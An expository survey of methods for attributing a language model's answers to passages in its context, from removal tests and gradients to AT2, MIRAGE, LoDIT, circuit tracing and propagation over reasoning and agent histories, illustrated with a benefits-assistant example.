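When Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite in 2024, they compared it with a simple attention score, which averages the attention weights over all heads and layers and then sums them for each sentence. The score came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. This difference was not apparent from the weights themselves and showed up only in removal tests.

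### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a program can calculate how much a tiny change in each of those numbers would raise or lower the log-probability of the claim. The usual score for token i, whose embedding is eᵢ, is the overall size of

∂ log p(claim | context, question) / ∂eᵢ

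One backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back to the input, gives the scores for all tokens at once, while leave-one-out needs a separate run for each passage.

However, deleting a passage is a large change, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to its effect. If the regulation and the leaflet both give the figure, a slight change to either "90" may barely change the probability of the claim. Both gradients would then be small, even though deleting both passages in the earlier example would cut the probability from 0.90 to 0.10. Researchers call this saturation. Taking only the size of the gradient also discards its direction, so passage C again appears to have contributed to the claim.

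Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by collecting gradients along a path from a neutral input, the baseline x′, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the output the user wants to explain, and the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and f(x′). Someone has to choose the baseline x′, which could be all zeros, padding or random text, and Bau Lab warns that this choice can change the scores dramatically. According to the notes, the method takes about 50 to 300 passes, more than the 32 removals ContextCite often needs.

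Any such method should at least pass a test that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and computed the explanations again. The explanations from simple gradients and integrated gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces attractive pictures, gave similar results for both models. Passing this test shows that a method responds to what the model has learned, but the method can still wrongly rank the leaflet above the regulation.

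### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention across heads treats every head as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how this loses useful information, using a report on an American football game. When asked for a kicker's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As the model wrote the second sentence, one head in layer 19 put high weight on those three numbers in the report, while two other heads put high weight on apparently unrelated words.

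Their method, AT2, learns from removal tests how much to rely on each head:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and have the model answer them.
2. For each example, hide a random half of the context tokens, measure the probability of a sentence from the original answer, and repeat this 32 times.
3. Record how much attention each head gave to each context token when the model wrote that sentence.
4. Find one coefficient per head, so that attention weighted by these coefficients predicts the probabilities from step 2 as well as possible across all the examples.
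5. For a new answer, apply the same coefficients to its attention weights, with no further removals.

The score of a span s is

τ(s) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the total attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of the span, averaged over the tokens of the claim, and θₗₕ is the coefficient of that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 coefficients. A coefficient can be negative, so unlike averaged attention, AT2 can give a span a negative score.

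Training AT2 takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. ContextCite would need the same number of runs to attribute 2,000 answers with 32 removals each, so AT2 saves compute for an operator who attributes more answers than that. After training, scoring a new answer on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from HotpotQA took less than half the time of a single run, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

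Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. AT2 beat gradients and averaged attention on both the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. It performed about as well as ContextCite run with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.

Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions gave similar results to those learned from the task at hand, and coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for whole sentences. This is good evidence that an operator could train AT2 once and use it on many kinds of question. An operator who replaces the model would have to repeat the training, because the coefficients refer to particular heads in that model.

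Two features of AT2's training limit what an auditor can learn from its scores. AT2 is trained to maximise the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects, and that correlation would stay the same if every score were multiplied by ten. The scores can therefore rank the regulation above the opening hours, but they don't show how far the probability would fall without the regulation. A score of zero predicts that removing the span would change nothing, but there is no fixed value above which a score means a large influence. AT2 also predicts the effect of removing several spans by adding up their scores, as ContextCite does, so it probably has the same difficulty distinguishing two passages that can replace each other from two that the model needs together.

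### MIRAGE: finding the tokens that depend on the context

A removal test normally uses only the probability of the words in the claim. Two methods also use the probabilities that the model assigns to all the words it could have written instead. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) present the first, MIRAGE, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

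MIRAGE begins by scoring the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without any of them. For each token of the answer, it measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(t) log [ P(t) / P₀(t) ]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, P is the probability with the documents, and P₀ is the probability without them. MIRAGE treats tokens with a high divergence as dependent on the context.

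MIRAGE then looks for the passages responsible. Suppose the benefits assistant wrote "90" but would have written "28" without any passages. MIRAGE computes the probabilities of "90" and "28" with the documents in place, then calculates the gradient of the difference for every context token. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. The procedure needs two ordinary runs, one backward pass for each token that depends on the context, and a model whose weights (its learned numbers) are open.

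The first step handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out does because it removes the regulation and the leaflet together. The divergence at "90" is therefore high even if either passage alone would have been enough. The second step lacks this advantage because it depends on a simple gradient.

Setting the threshold is harder. By default, MIRAGE counts a token as dependent on the context if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the same answer. If every divergence in an answer were a hundred times smaller, it would still select the same tokens, so it may cite documents for an answer that barely depends on them. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which avoids this problem but requires human-labelled examples.

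In tests on 1,144 examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time with the fixed threshold and 83.4% with the default one. A large program for judging entailment reached 84.2% when a translation service first translated everything into English and 68.0% without translation. The labelers judged whether a document supported the answer, so these figures measure how well MIRAGE finds support.

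The second test used longer answers from two seven-billion-parameter models. Here the entailment program scored each set of citations with F1, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of needed citations that are present. On Zephyr, MIRAGE scored 45.6 and the model's own citations scored 30.6. On Llama 2, the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0.

This kind of test can miss a document's influence. In one example, a user asked why a library bar code sets off the security alarm, and Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. Document 3 explained that entering a code stops the siren after someone sets it off by accident. Zephyr and the entailment program both cited document 3 for the sentence, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document describes stopping an alarm, not preventing one.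 As a measurement of influence, it was more likely a failure, because the code and the keypad probably came from document 3, which the model misread. Deleting document 3 and scoring the sentence again would have helped settle this.

### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to deleting one sentence at a time, but compare the full set of probabilities before and after. Their method, ARC-JSD, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

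JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 bit, its maximum, when they don't overlap. ARC-JSD scores each sentence by adding up the divergences over all the tokens of the answer. In one example, Qwen2-1.5B answered "A mosquito has two wings," and the method picked out a sentence that mentions "a pair of wings". The token "two" contributed more to that sentence's score than any other token. The method needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each step, but no gradients or attention weights.

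Li and colleagues tested four models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. They counted an attribution as correct if the dataset marks the highest-scoring sentence as evidence. ARC-JSD improved accuracy over the other methods by about 10.7% on average. This comparison, too, measures how well a method finds the sentences that support an answer.

The ARC-JSD paper overstates how much compute its method saves over ContextCite. On MuSiQue, where a context has about 94 sentences, the paper's formula gives ContextCite with 256 removals about 7.5 times the compute of ARC-JSD. But the formula assumes that each of the 256 runs reads 256 sentences, while ContextCite keeps only about half the context, or 47 sentences. Correcting this reduces the ratio to about 1.4. With 32 removals, ContextCite uses less compute than ARC-JSD, by a factor of nearly six.

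How low scores are interpreted matters more for an audit. Li and colleagues propose reporting "no evidence passage was used" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, because either the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. An explicit result like this is valuable, but it is unreliable when passages repeat a fact. Take the earlier case in which the claim has a probability of 0.90 with both passages and 0.88 with either one. If only the figure changes and there is only one rival figure, deleting one passage produces a divergence of about 0.0007 bits, whereas deleting both produces 0.53 bits. Each passage alone scores far below the threshold, so applying the rule would produce a false report that neither was used.

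ARC-JSD also ignores the direction of a change. If deleting passage C makes "90 days" more likely, C gets a positive score, as though it had contributed to the claim. An auditor can recover the direction from the same runs by checking whether the log-probability of the claim rose or fell.

Li and colleagues then applied the divergence to individual heads and MLPs, and the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the upper layers. On 200 HotpotQA questions that Qwen2 7B had got wrong, they damped the five highest-scoring components when those components pushed away from the answer. The share of answers that contradicted the truth even though the attributed passages contained it fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Damping five random components in the same way reduced it only to 12.7%. This suggests that the high-scoring components play a part in using context, but it doesn't show what happened in any single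 answer.

### LoDIT: document labels as a by-product of writing

All the methods so far examine an answer after the model has written it. LoDIT, introduced in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno et al., 2025), attributes the answer as the model writes it.

LoDIT places a label such as "AA" or "BB" before and after each document in the prompt. At every step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, including the labels, even though it never writes them. LoDIT uses the logit of "AA" as the measure of document AA's contribution to the next token. It attributes a sentence to a document if its label's logit is above 3 for more than 75% of the tokens in the sentence.

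An ordinary model's label logits are unreliable for this purpose because models are biased towards some labels and positions regardless of content. Albarede and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 20,312 examples, each with a correct answer and the documents it should cite. The training pushed a document's label logit towards 4 if the correct answer cites it and towards 2 for other documents in the context, with lower targets for labels that did not belong there. The logits scored 55.1 on the ASQA dataset before this training and 70.9 after it, on an overall measure that also covers correct answers and justified refusals.

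The table gives the F1 score for citations that the documents support, all with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 52.9 | 23.7 | 39.5 |
| The model trained to write its own citations | 84.5 | 51.1 | 39.9 |
| LoDIT | 82.7 | 41.9 | 53.3 |

LoDIT clearly outperforms MIRAGE, which had no such training, but a model trained to write its own citations beats LoDIT on two of the three datasets. LoDIT is fast, taking about 403 milliseconds per question on ASQA. Its overall score was highest with five documents, the number used in training, and fell with more or fewer.

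Albarede and colleagues' experiments don't establish their claim that the logits capture the causal influence of each document. The training targets come from correct citations, so the logits predict which documents ought to support a sentence. The citation score tests the same thing. If a model had learned the 90-day rule and ignored the regulation, LoDIT could still give the regulation a logit of 4 because it matches the sentence.

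In the paper, LoDIT outperformed a variant that ran the model with and without the documents, which scored 50.4 overall on ASQA and took 771 milliseconds. But the variant measured the change in the probability of the label, not of the claim, so the comparison provides little evidence about removal tests. A direct check would delete the documents that LoDIT names and see whether the claim becomes less likely. The result would still apply only to the specially trained model, and an auditor couldn't use it to explain an answer that a different model had already given.

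### Circuit tracing

AT2, MIRAGE and LoDIT use internal signals without explaining them. Circuit tracing, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, tries to identify the steps by which the model computed a token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

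The units inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using features. A feature is a unit that is rarely active and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

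For a small 18-layer model, the substitute with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set included only prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers correct every error in the substitute and copy the original model's attention weights. The output then matches exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the steps leading to it may still differ.

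They then draw an attribution graph, which links prompt tokens, active features, leftover errors and possible output tokens. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by a connection weight. Unlike token influence graphs, which connect only pieces of text, these graphs describe the model's internal features. A full graph can have millions of links. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and a person then has to group and label them.

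For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph of Haiku showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A removal test could have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

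The researchers estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, which they selected for publication, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Because the method copies the attention weights, it traces what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In an example with the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", the model completed the acronym correctly, but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where other parts of the model directed their attention. This omission is especially serious for questions about retrieved passages. In the benefits example, a graph might show that "90" came from the regulation without showing why the model used that figure instead of the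 30 days in passage C.

Since then, several groups have made the method easier to use. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for open models and again cautioned that the graphs only partially reveal the steps. *ADAG* (2026) speeds up the computation on Llama 3.1 8B and describes the graphs automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the features, which saves much of the manual work, but the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs.

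Long contexts remain difficult to trace. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, runs a two-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. It skips prompts of more than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph. That prompt limit is roughly 90 English words, while the contexts in Li and colleagues' HotpotQA questions averaged 940 words. These settings reflect one project's hardware, and a larger budget would allow longer prompts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens of a model's written reasoning. An auditor could likewise trace only the token "90".

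### Partial attribution and circuit tracing compared

| | Partial attribution | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which spans influenced this claim? | Through which internal steps did the model compute this token? |
| Access needed | Output probabilities for ContextCite and ARC-JSD; attention weights for AT2; gradients for MIRAGE; further training for LoDIT | The model's weights and a transcoder trained for that model |
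| Cost per claim | From less than half a run for AT2 to one run per sentence for ARC-JSD | One graph per token, plus the work of grouping and interpreting its features |
| Coverage | A score for every span and almost any claim, right or wrong | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried |
| Usual test of a result | Remove the highest-scoring spans and measure the claim's probability, or compare them with spans that people marked as evidence | Suppress or swap features in the original model and observe the output |

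The two entries for coverage measure different things, so they don't show that partial attribution works four times as often. AT2 returns a number whether or not its coefficients suit the case, so its complete coverage isn't evidence of accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues' figure is based on their judgement of how much they learned from each graph.

Needing a transcoder is a considerable obstacle in practice. The *circuit-tracer* library, according to its PyPI page, works with models that already have one. For any other model, someone would have to train a transcoder first, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge can require considerable expense and effort. An outside auditor of a commercial service could train one only with access to the model's weights.

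### Whether an audit needs the mechanism

One argument for partial attribution is that an auditor can rely on a measured effect without knowing what produced it. If deleting the leaflet cuts the probability of the 90-day claim from 0.90 to 0.10, the leaflet influenced that claim in that context. That would be true whether the model copied the figure directly or reached it through a dozen intermediate steps.

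The way researchers use circuit tracing lends this argument some support. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and consider an intervention's effect on the model's actual output the most important check. If researchers use measured effects to decide whether a proposed mechanism is real, the validity of those effects can't depend on the mechanism.

The argument is weaker when deleting a passage causes little or no drop. The model may not have used the passage, may have drawn the same fact from elsewhere in the context, or may have learned it in training. A reliable account of the mechanism could distinguish these explanations, although deleting repeated passages together can partly do so.

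The opposing argument is that without knowing the mechanism, nobody can tell when a measurement will fail on new inputs. Averaged attention, for example, worked on Llama-3-8B but failed on Phi-3-mini, so a researcher who had tested it only on Llama-3-8B could reasonably but wrongly have recommended it for Phi-3-mini. LoDIT's scores also fell when the number of documents differed from the number in training.

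This objection applies most strongly to methods that learn to predict influence from earlier answers, such as AT2 and LoDIT. It applies less to a removal test, which the auditor runs on the answer in question. The test still depends on the model behaving normally when part of its context is missing, but not on the answer resembling those used for training.

An auditor who knows the mechanism can anticipate problems that a collection of scores can't reveal. For example, van Dort and Heuss found that citations depend on cues such as matching names, so an auditor could predict trouble with two benefits that have similar names, even if no such case had yet appeared in the log. The objection is therefore right about the value of mechanisms, but circuit tracing can rarely identify them yet. It often yields little insight, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to one passage and not another.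 Each graph also describes a single prompt, so it too may not apply to the next one.

An operator who uses a fast method such as AT2 can check it by running removal tests on a random sample of real answers. If the method agrees with the tests on all 300 answers in a sample, the operator can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar answers. This result applies only to the conditions sampled, so the operator would need a new sample after a change of model, a new type of document or an attempt to plant misleading text.

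## Influence that passes through the model's own words

The removal test defined earlier deletes a passage but keeps whatever the model wrote before the claim. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes an input to every later token. Suppose the benefits assistant first writes a note, "The regulation gives 90 days for this benefit", and then tells the user, "You must claim within 90 days." If the experimenter deletes the regulation and scores the claim again, the model can still copy the figure from the note. The probability of the claim barely changes, even though the figure came from the regulation.

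If S is the selection of passages and r is a piece of reasoning, the probability of the claim is

p(claim | S) = Σ p(r | S) × p(claim | S, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning that the model might have written. The removal test changes S only in the second factor, so it measures the passage's direct effect. The regulation acted mostly through the first factor, by making a note containing "90 days" more likely. This is an indirect effect.

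An experimenter can capture both effects by deleting the passage and letting the model reason afresh. But each new answer follows only one of the model's possible lines of reasoning, so the experimenter needs many answers. Scoring the original reasoning and the claim together as one text takes less compute and includes the indirect effect, but it also credits a passage for reasoning that had no bearing on the claim. For example, if the assistant had noted the office's opening hours while reasoning, passage E would get a high score.

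### The Attribution Contract

Researchers often leave unstated which of these effects their scores measure. Nguyen proposes that they specify five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract.

| Choice | What it settles | For the 90-day claim |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number the attribution explains | The log-probability of "90" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The assistant's note, or nothing |
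| Output | Which part of the text to explain | The figure, the sentence or the whole answer |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, each depending on all earlier ones |
| Eligible features | What may receive credit | The passages alone, or the passages and the note |

In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The correct attribution for "noir" depends on which tokens can receive credit. If every earlier token can, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If only the prompt can, most of it goes to "black", and only this result shows where the meaning came from.

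Nguyen measured how much attribution a model's own words can receive, using 120 questions from a public dataset and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to answers of at most 16 tokens, with every earlier token eligible for attribution. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, received 10%, and the tokens that mark the format of the conversation received the remaining 36%.

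Nguyen then kept the model's earlier words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. This also reordered the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. Explaining the token's log-probability instead of its raw score, or logit, changed the order about as much.

The percentages are approximate. Integrated gradients should add up to the change in output they explain, but on OLMoE they missed by a median of 47% with 200 steps. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and its selection can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline to the real input. Freezing the selection reduced the gap to 17%. The prompts also contained no retrieved passages, and in a 16-token answer each token has few of the model's own words before it. The share attributed to those words could well be larger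 in a long piece of reasoning.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Even when the model's own words get a high score, the prompt may have mattered a great deal, because it may have shaped those words. Nguyen calls overlooking this the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, someone investigating an invented fact in a summary finds that most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary. They might blame the way the model generates text and never look for the sentence in the source document that misled it. An auditor could make the same mistake with the benefits assistant. If the note accounts for 80% of the influence on the claim, the auditor might decide that the assistant made up the figure.

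To prevent this misreading, Nguyen keeps the model's earlier words fixed and gives credit only to the source document. The scores then miss the document's indirect effect through those words. If the model has already copied a figure from the regulation into its note, the regulation gets little credit when the model repeats the figure. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores measure the prompt's contribution given the earlier words, not the model's total behaviour. To credit the regulation properly, an auditor also has to find out what influenced the note.

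### How CAGE follows influence back to the prompt

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this for every sentence the model wrote. Its method, CAGE, has four steps.

1. Split the prompt and the output into sentences.
2. Use an existing method, such as leave-one-out or integrated gradients, to score the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence of the output. The scores form a table T, with a row for each sentence that the model wrote and a column for each sentence that may have influenced it.
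3. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide each row by its total so that it becomes a set of shares adding up to 1.
4. Pass the share of each sentence that the model wrote back to the sentences that influenced it, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

Step 3 turns the table T into a table A:

Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

A contains the direct shares. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, multiplying again gives the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

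Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because only earlier sentences can influence a later one, so no path can be longer than the text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that take images as well as text.

Walker and Ewetz call their result an attribution graph, but unlike the graphs of circuit tracing, it is a token influence graph.

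An invented example shows what propagation changes. Passage 1 is the regulation, and passage 2 is the old leaflet. The assistant writes one reasoning sentence and then the claim.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct shares for the reasoning sentence | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Direct shares for the claim | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Influence on the claim through the reasoning sentence | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | – |
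| Total for the claim | **0.77** | **0.23** | – |

A method that counts only direct effects ranks the leaflet first, with three times the regulation's score. After propagation, the regulation scores more than three times as high as the leaflet. An auditor who relied on the direct scores would report that the claim rested mainly on the leaflet, which had been withdrawn.

### What CAGE gained in tests

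Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested five existing methods with and without CAGE's propagation, using three datasets. In Facts, a model has to repeat some of the statements in its prompt. Math contains arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and MorehopQA contains questions that take several steps to answer.

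In deletion tests, the researchers removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset, which is consistent evidence that propagation helps. However, the tests scored the model's original words and did not have it reason again without the removed sentences, so they don't show whether it would have reached a different answer.

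The paper's abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of "up to 40%", but that figure comes from a different measure, which Walker and Ewetz applied only to Math. This measure counts a sentence needed for the solution as covered if its share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. That maximum was a rise in coverage from 0.196 to 0.458, so more than half of the needed sentences still fell outside the range. The measure also gives higher scores to methods that spread credit evenly, even if the model relied on some of the sentences more than others.

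### Where its assumptions can mislead

CAGE counts only positive influence and sets negative influence to zero. Suppose passage C, which gives a 30-day limit for another benefit, leads the assistant to write, "The 30-day limit does not apply here." That sentence makes "90 days" more likely, while passage C directly makes it less likely. The two effects may cancel out, but CAGE keeps only the positive one, so passage C appears to have contributed to the claim.

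Walker and Ewetz defend excluding negative values by arguing that they make the calculation unstable. In their examples without the constraints, some scores grew enormous, and others changed sign along the path and cancelled the credit of important sentences. They also compared versions of CAGE on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, using a deletion score on which lower is better. When CAGE used scores from sentence removal, dropping the division by row totals worsened the result from 0.186 to 0.212, and allowing negative values as well gave 0.214. They write that relaxing either rule "consistently degrades performance", but when CAGE used attention combined with gradients, dropping the division improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. The constraints probably keep the sums stable, but the negative influence they discard may still matter.

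A more serious consequence for an audit is that dividing by row totals makes the prompt's shares add up to 1, however little the prompt mattered. The regulation would get 0.77 if removing all the passages cut the probability of the claim from 0.90 to 0.10, and it could get the same 0.77 if the probability fell only to 0.89. An auditor therefore has to report the size of the overall effect separately.

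The propagation step also assumes that influence is linear. When CAGE multiplies 0.8 by 0.9, it assumes that what the claim draws from the reasoning sentence came from the passages in the same proportions as the whole sentence. That can be wrong if the sentence contains two facts. Suppose the assistant writes, "The limit is 90 days, and the office may accept late claims", drawing half from the regulation and half from passage D. If the claim draws 0.8 from this sentence but uses only the 90-day figure, CAGE still assigns passage D an influence of 0.4. Scoring each clause separately would avoid this error but would require a larger table.

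A further problem is that a reasoning sentence often repeats a passage. When "90 days" appears in both the regulation and the note, both get leave-one-out scores near zero, as do two passages that give the same figure. CAGE then divides these scores by their tiny total, which can turn small measurement errors into large shares.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the negative effects. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes each sentence of the question and the reasoning once and scores all later sentences in the same run. A text of 40 sentences therefore needs about 40 runs, although it contains 780 pairs of sentences. AttriCoT then fits a linear formula in which each earlier sentence can raise or lower the probability of a later one. This maps the direct links between sentences, but AttriCoT does not add up the paths those links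 form, so it does not trace a claim back to its sources.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. In 19 of 20 cases, deleting the sentences AttriCoT ranked highest lowered the log-probability of later text more than deleting those its closest competitor ranked highest, though often by a small margin. The competitor ranks sentences by changes in the whole distribution of possible words, so a test based on the log-probability of the original words favours AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues also name the linear formula as a limitation.

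They also found that the question strongly influenced the first sentences of the reasoning. Its influence then weakened and rose again, peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this explanation. If the influence of retrieved passages follows the same pattern, an auditor who traced only the opening sentences would miss part of it.

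### Reasoning that comes after the decision

A path through the visible reasoning may look convincing without having led to the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely the final answer was after each reasoning step. The models typically moved from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

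Suppose the assistant settles on 90 days after reading the leaflet, then writes, "The regulation confirms this." A method that matches texts might trace the claim through that sentence, because it is about the regulation and agrees with the claim. An auditor should first check whether the model had already settled on the answer when it wrote the sentence.

The text alone may not be enough to make this check. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found that they could identify the important reasoning steps better from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, than from its words. They could predict a step's importance from the activations even before the model wrote the later steps. This favours methods with access to the model's internals, especially if the reasoning is long and repetitive.

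### Agents and the results of earlier steps

An agent is a system in which a language model acts in several steps, for example by calling a search tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A benefits agent might look up the user's record, search the regulations for the benefit listed in it, summarise the rule, and write a letter several steps later. By then, the model may be relying on its own summary instead of the regulation.

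Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay such a history from the beginning. They reveal one step at a time and record how much each addition raises the log-probability of the agent's final action:

gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

The method then tests the individual sentences in the steps with the largest gains. In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The method credits a fact when it first appears, which suits a search for origins. But the researchers tested it on only eight cases, all of which they built themselves.

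*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared this step-by-step method with leave-one-out on 1,349 agent runs. Language models labelled the main cause of each action, and people reviewed the labels. The table shows how often each method ranked that cause first.

| Action | Leave-one-out, cause just before the action | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Step by step, cause further back |
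|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 30% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 95% | 45% | 13% |
| Action that served the user's task | 100% | 12% | 47% |

The perfect score comes from cases with only two candidates, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. Scores may drop in the other rows because later steps repeat the cause and can stand in for it when the experimenter deletes the original. But longer histories also contain more candidates, which could explain the drop too, and Chen and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Neither method is reliable enough to use alone when other steps lie between the cause and the action.

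*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) instead traces influence one step at a time. It uses an existing attribution method to find up to three earlier messages that influenced the claim. If the model wrote one of them, Tokengeist repeats the search from that message until it reaches something the user or developer wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it goes back to the model's request for that result and looks for the source of the request.

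In one conversation, an airline agent told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single search pointed to the message just before this claim, in which a tool confirmed the cancellation but gave no information about insurance. Tokengeist found an earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. It traced that decision to the customer's stated health reason and to an insurance entry in a tool result 19 messages before the claim. Tang and colleagues call a single search's failure to get past such intermediate messages "provenance collapse".

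The evaluation of Tokengeist used 3,592 passages of model output from a larger benchmark of 685 conversations. Across four open models, it found between 82% and 94% of the original sources, compared with between 11% and 38% for a single search. This measure doesn't penalise a method for naming extra sources. A stricter score, which also penalises wrong links, improved by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention methods, so the gain does not come merely from naming more sources.

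Other language models produced the reference answers, which marked where the information came from, not what had influenced the agent. Repeating Tokengeist's search raised the share of original sources found on the harder dataset from 40% to 77%, even with a scorer that compared only the meanings of texts. Tokengeist is therefore good at reconstructing the route information took through a transcript, but this reconstruction is weaker evidence of influence than a removal test. An audit of retrieved passages would also need a different stopping rule, because the regulation enters the conversation as a tool result and the auditor needs the search to stop there instead of continuing to the user's request.

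### Hosted models and hidden reasoning

Many agents run on commercial models that outsiders can reach only over the internet. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, studied what an auditor can learn from a record of such an agent's messages and actions. They let the auditor ask a specific question about an action, since one action can have several sources. If an agent cancels a flight booking, the airline's policy may explain why the agent was allowed to cancel, while the customer's first message explains which booking the agent chose.

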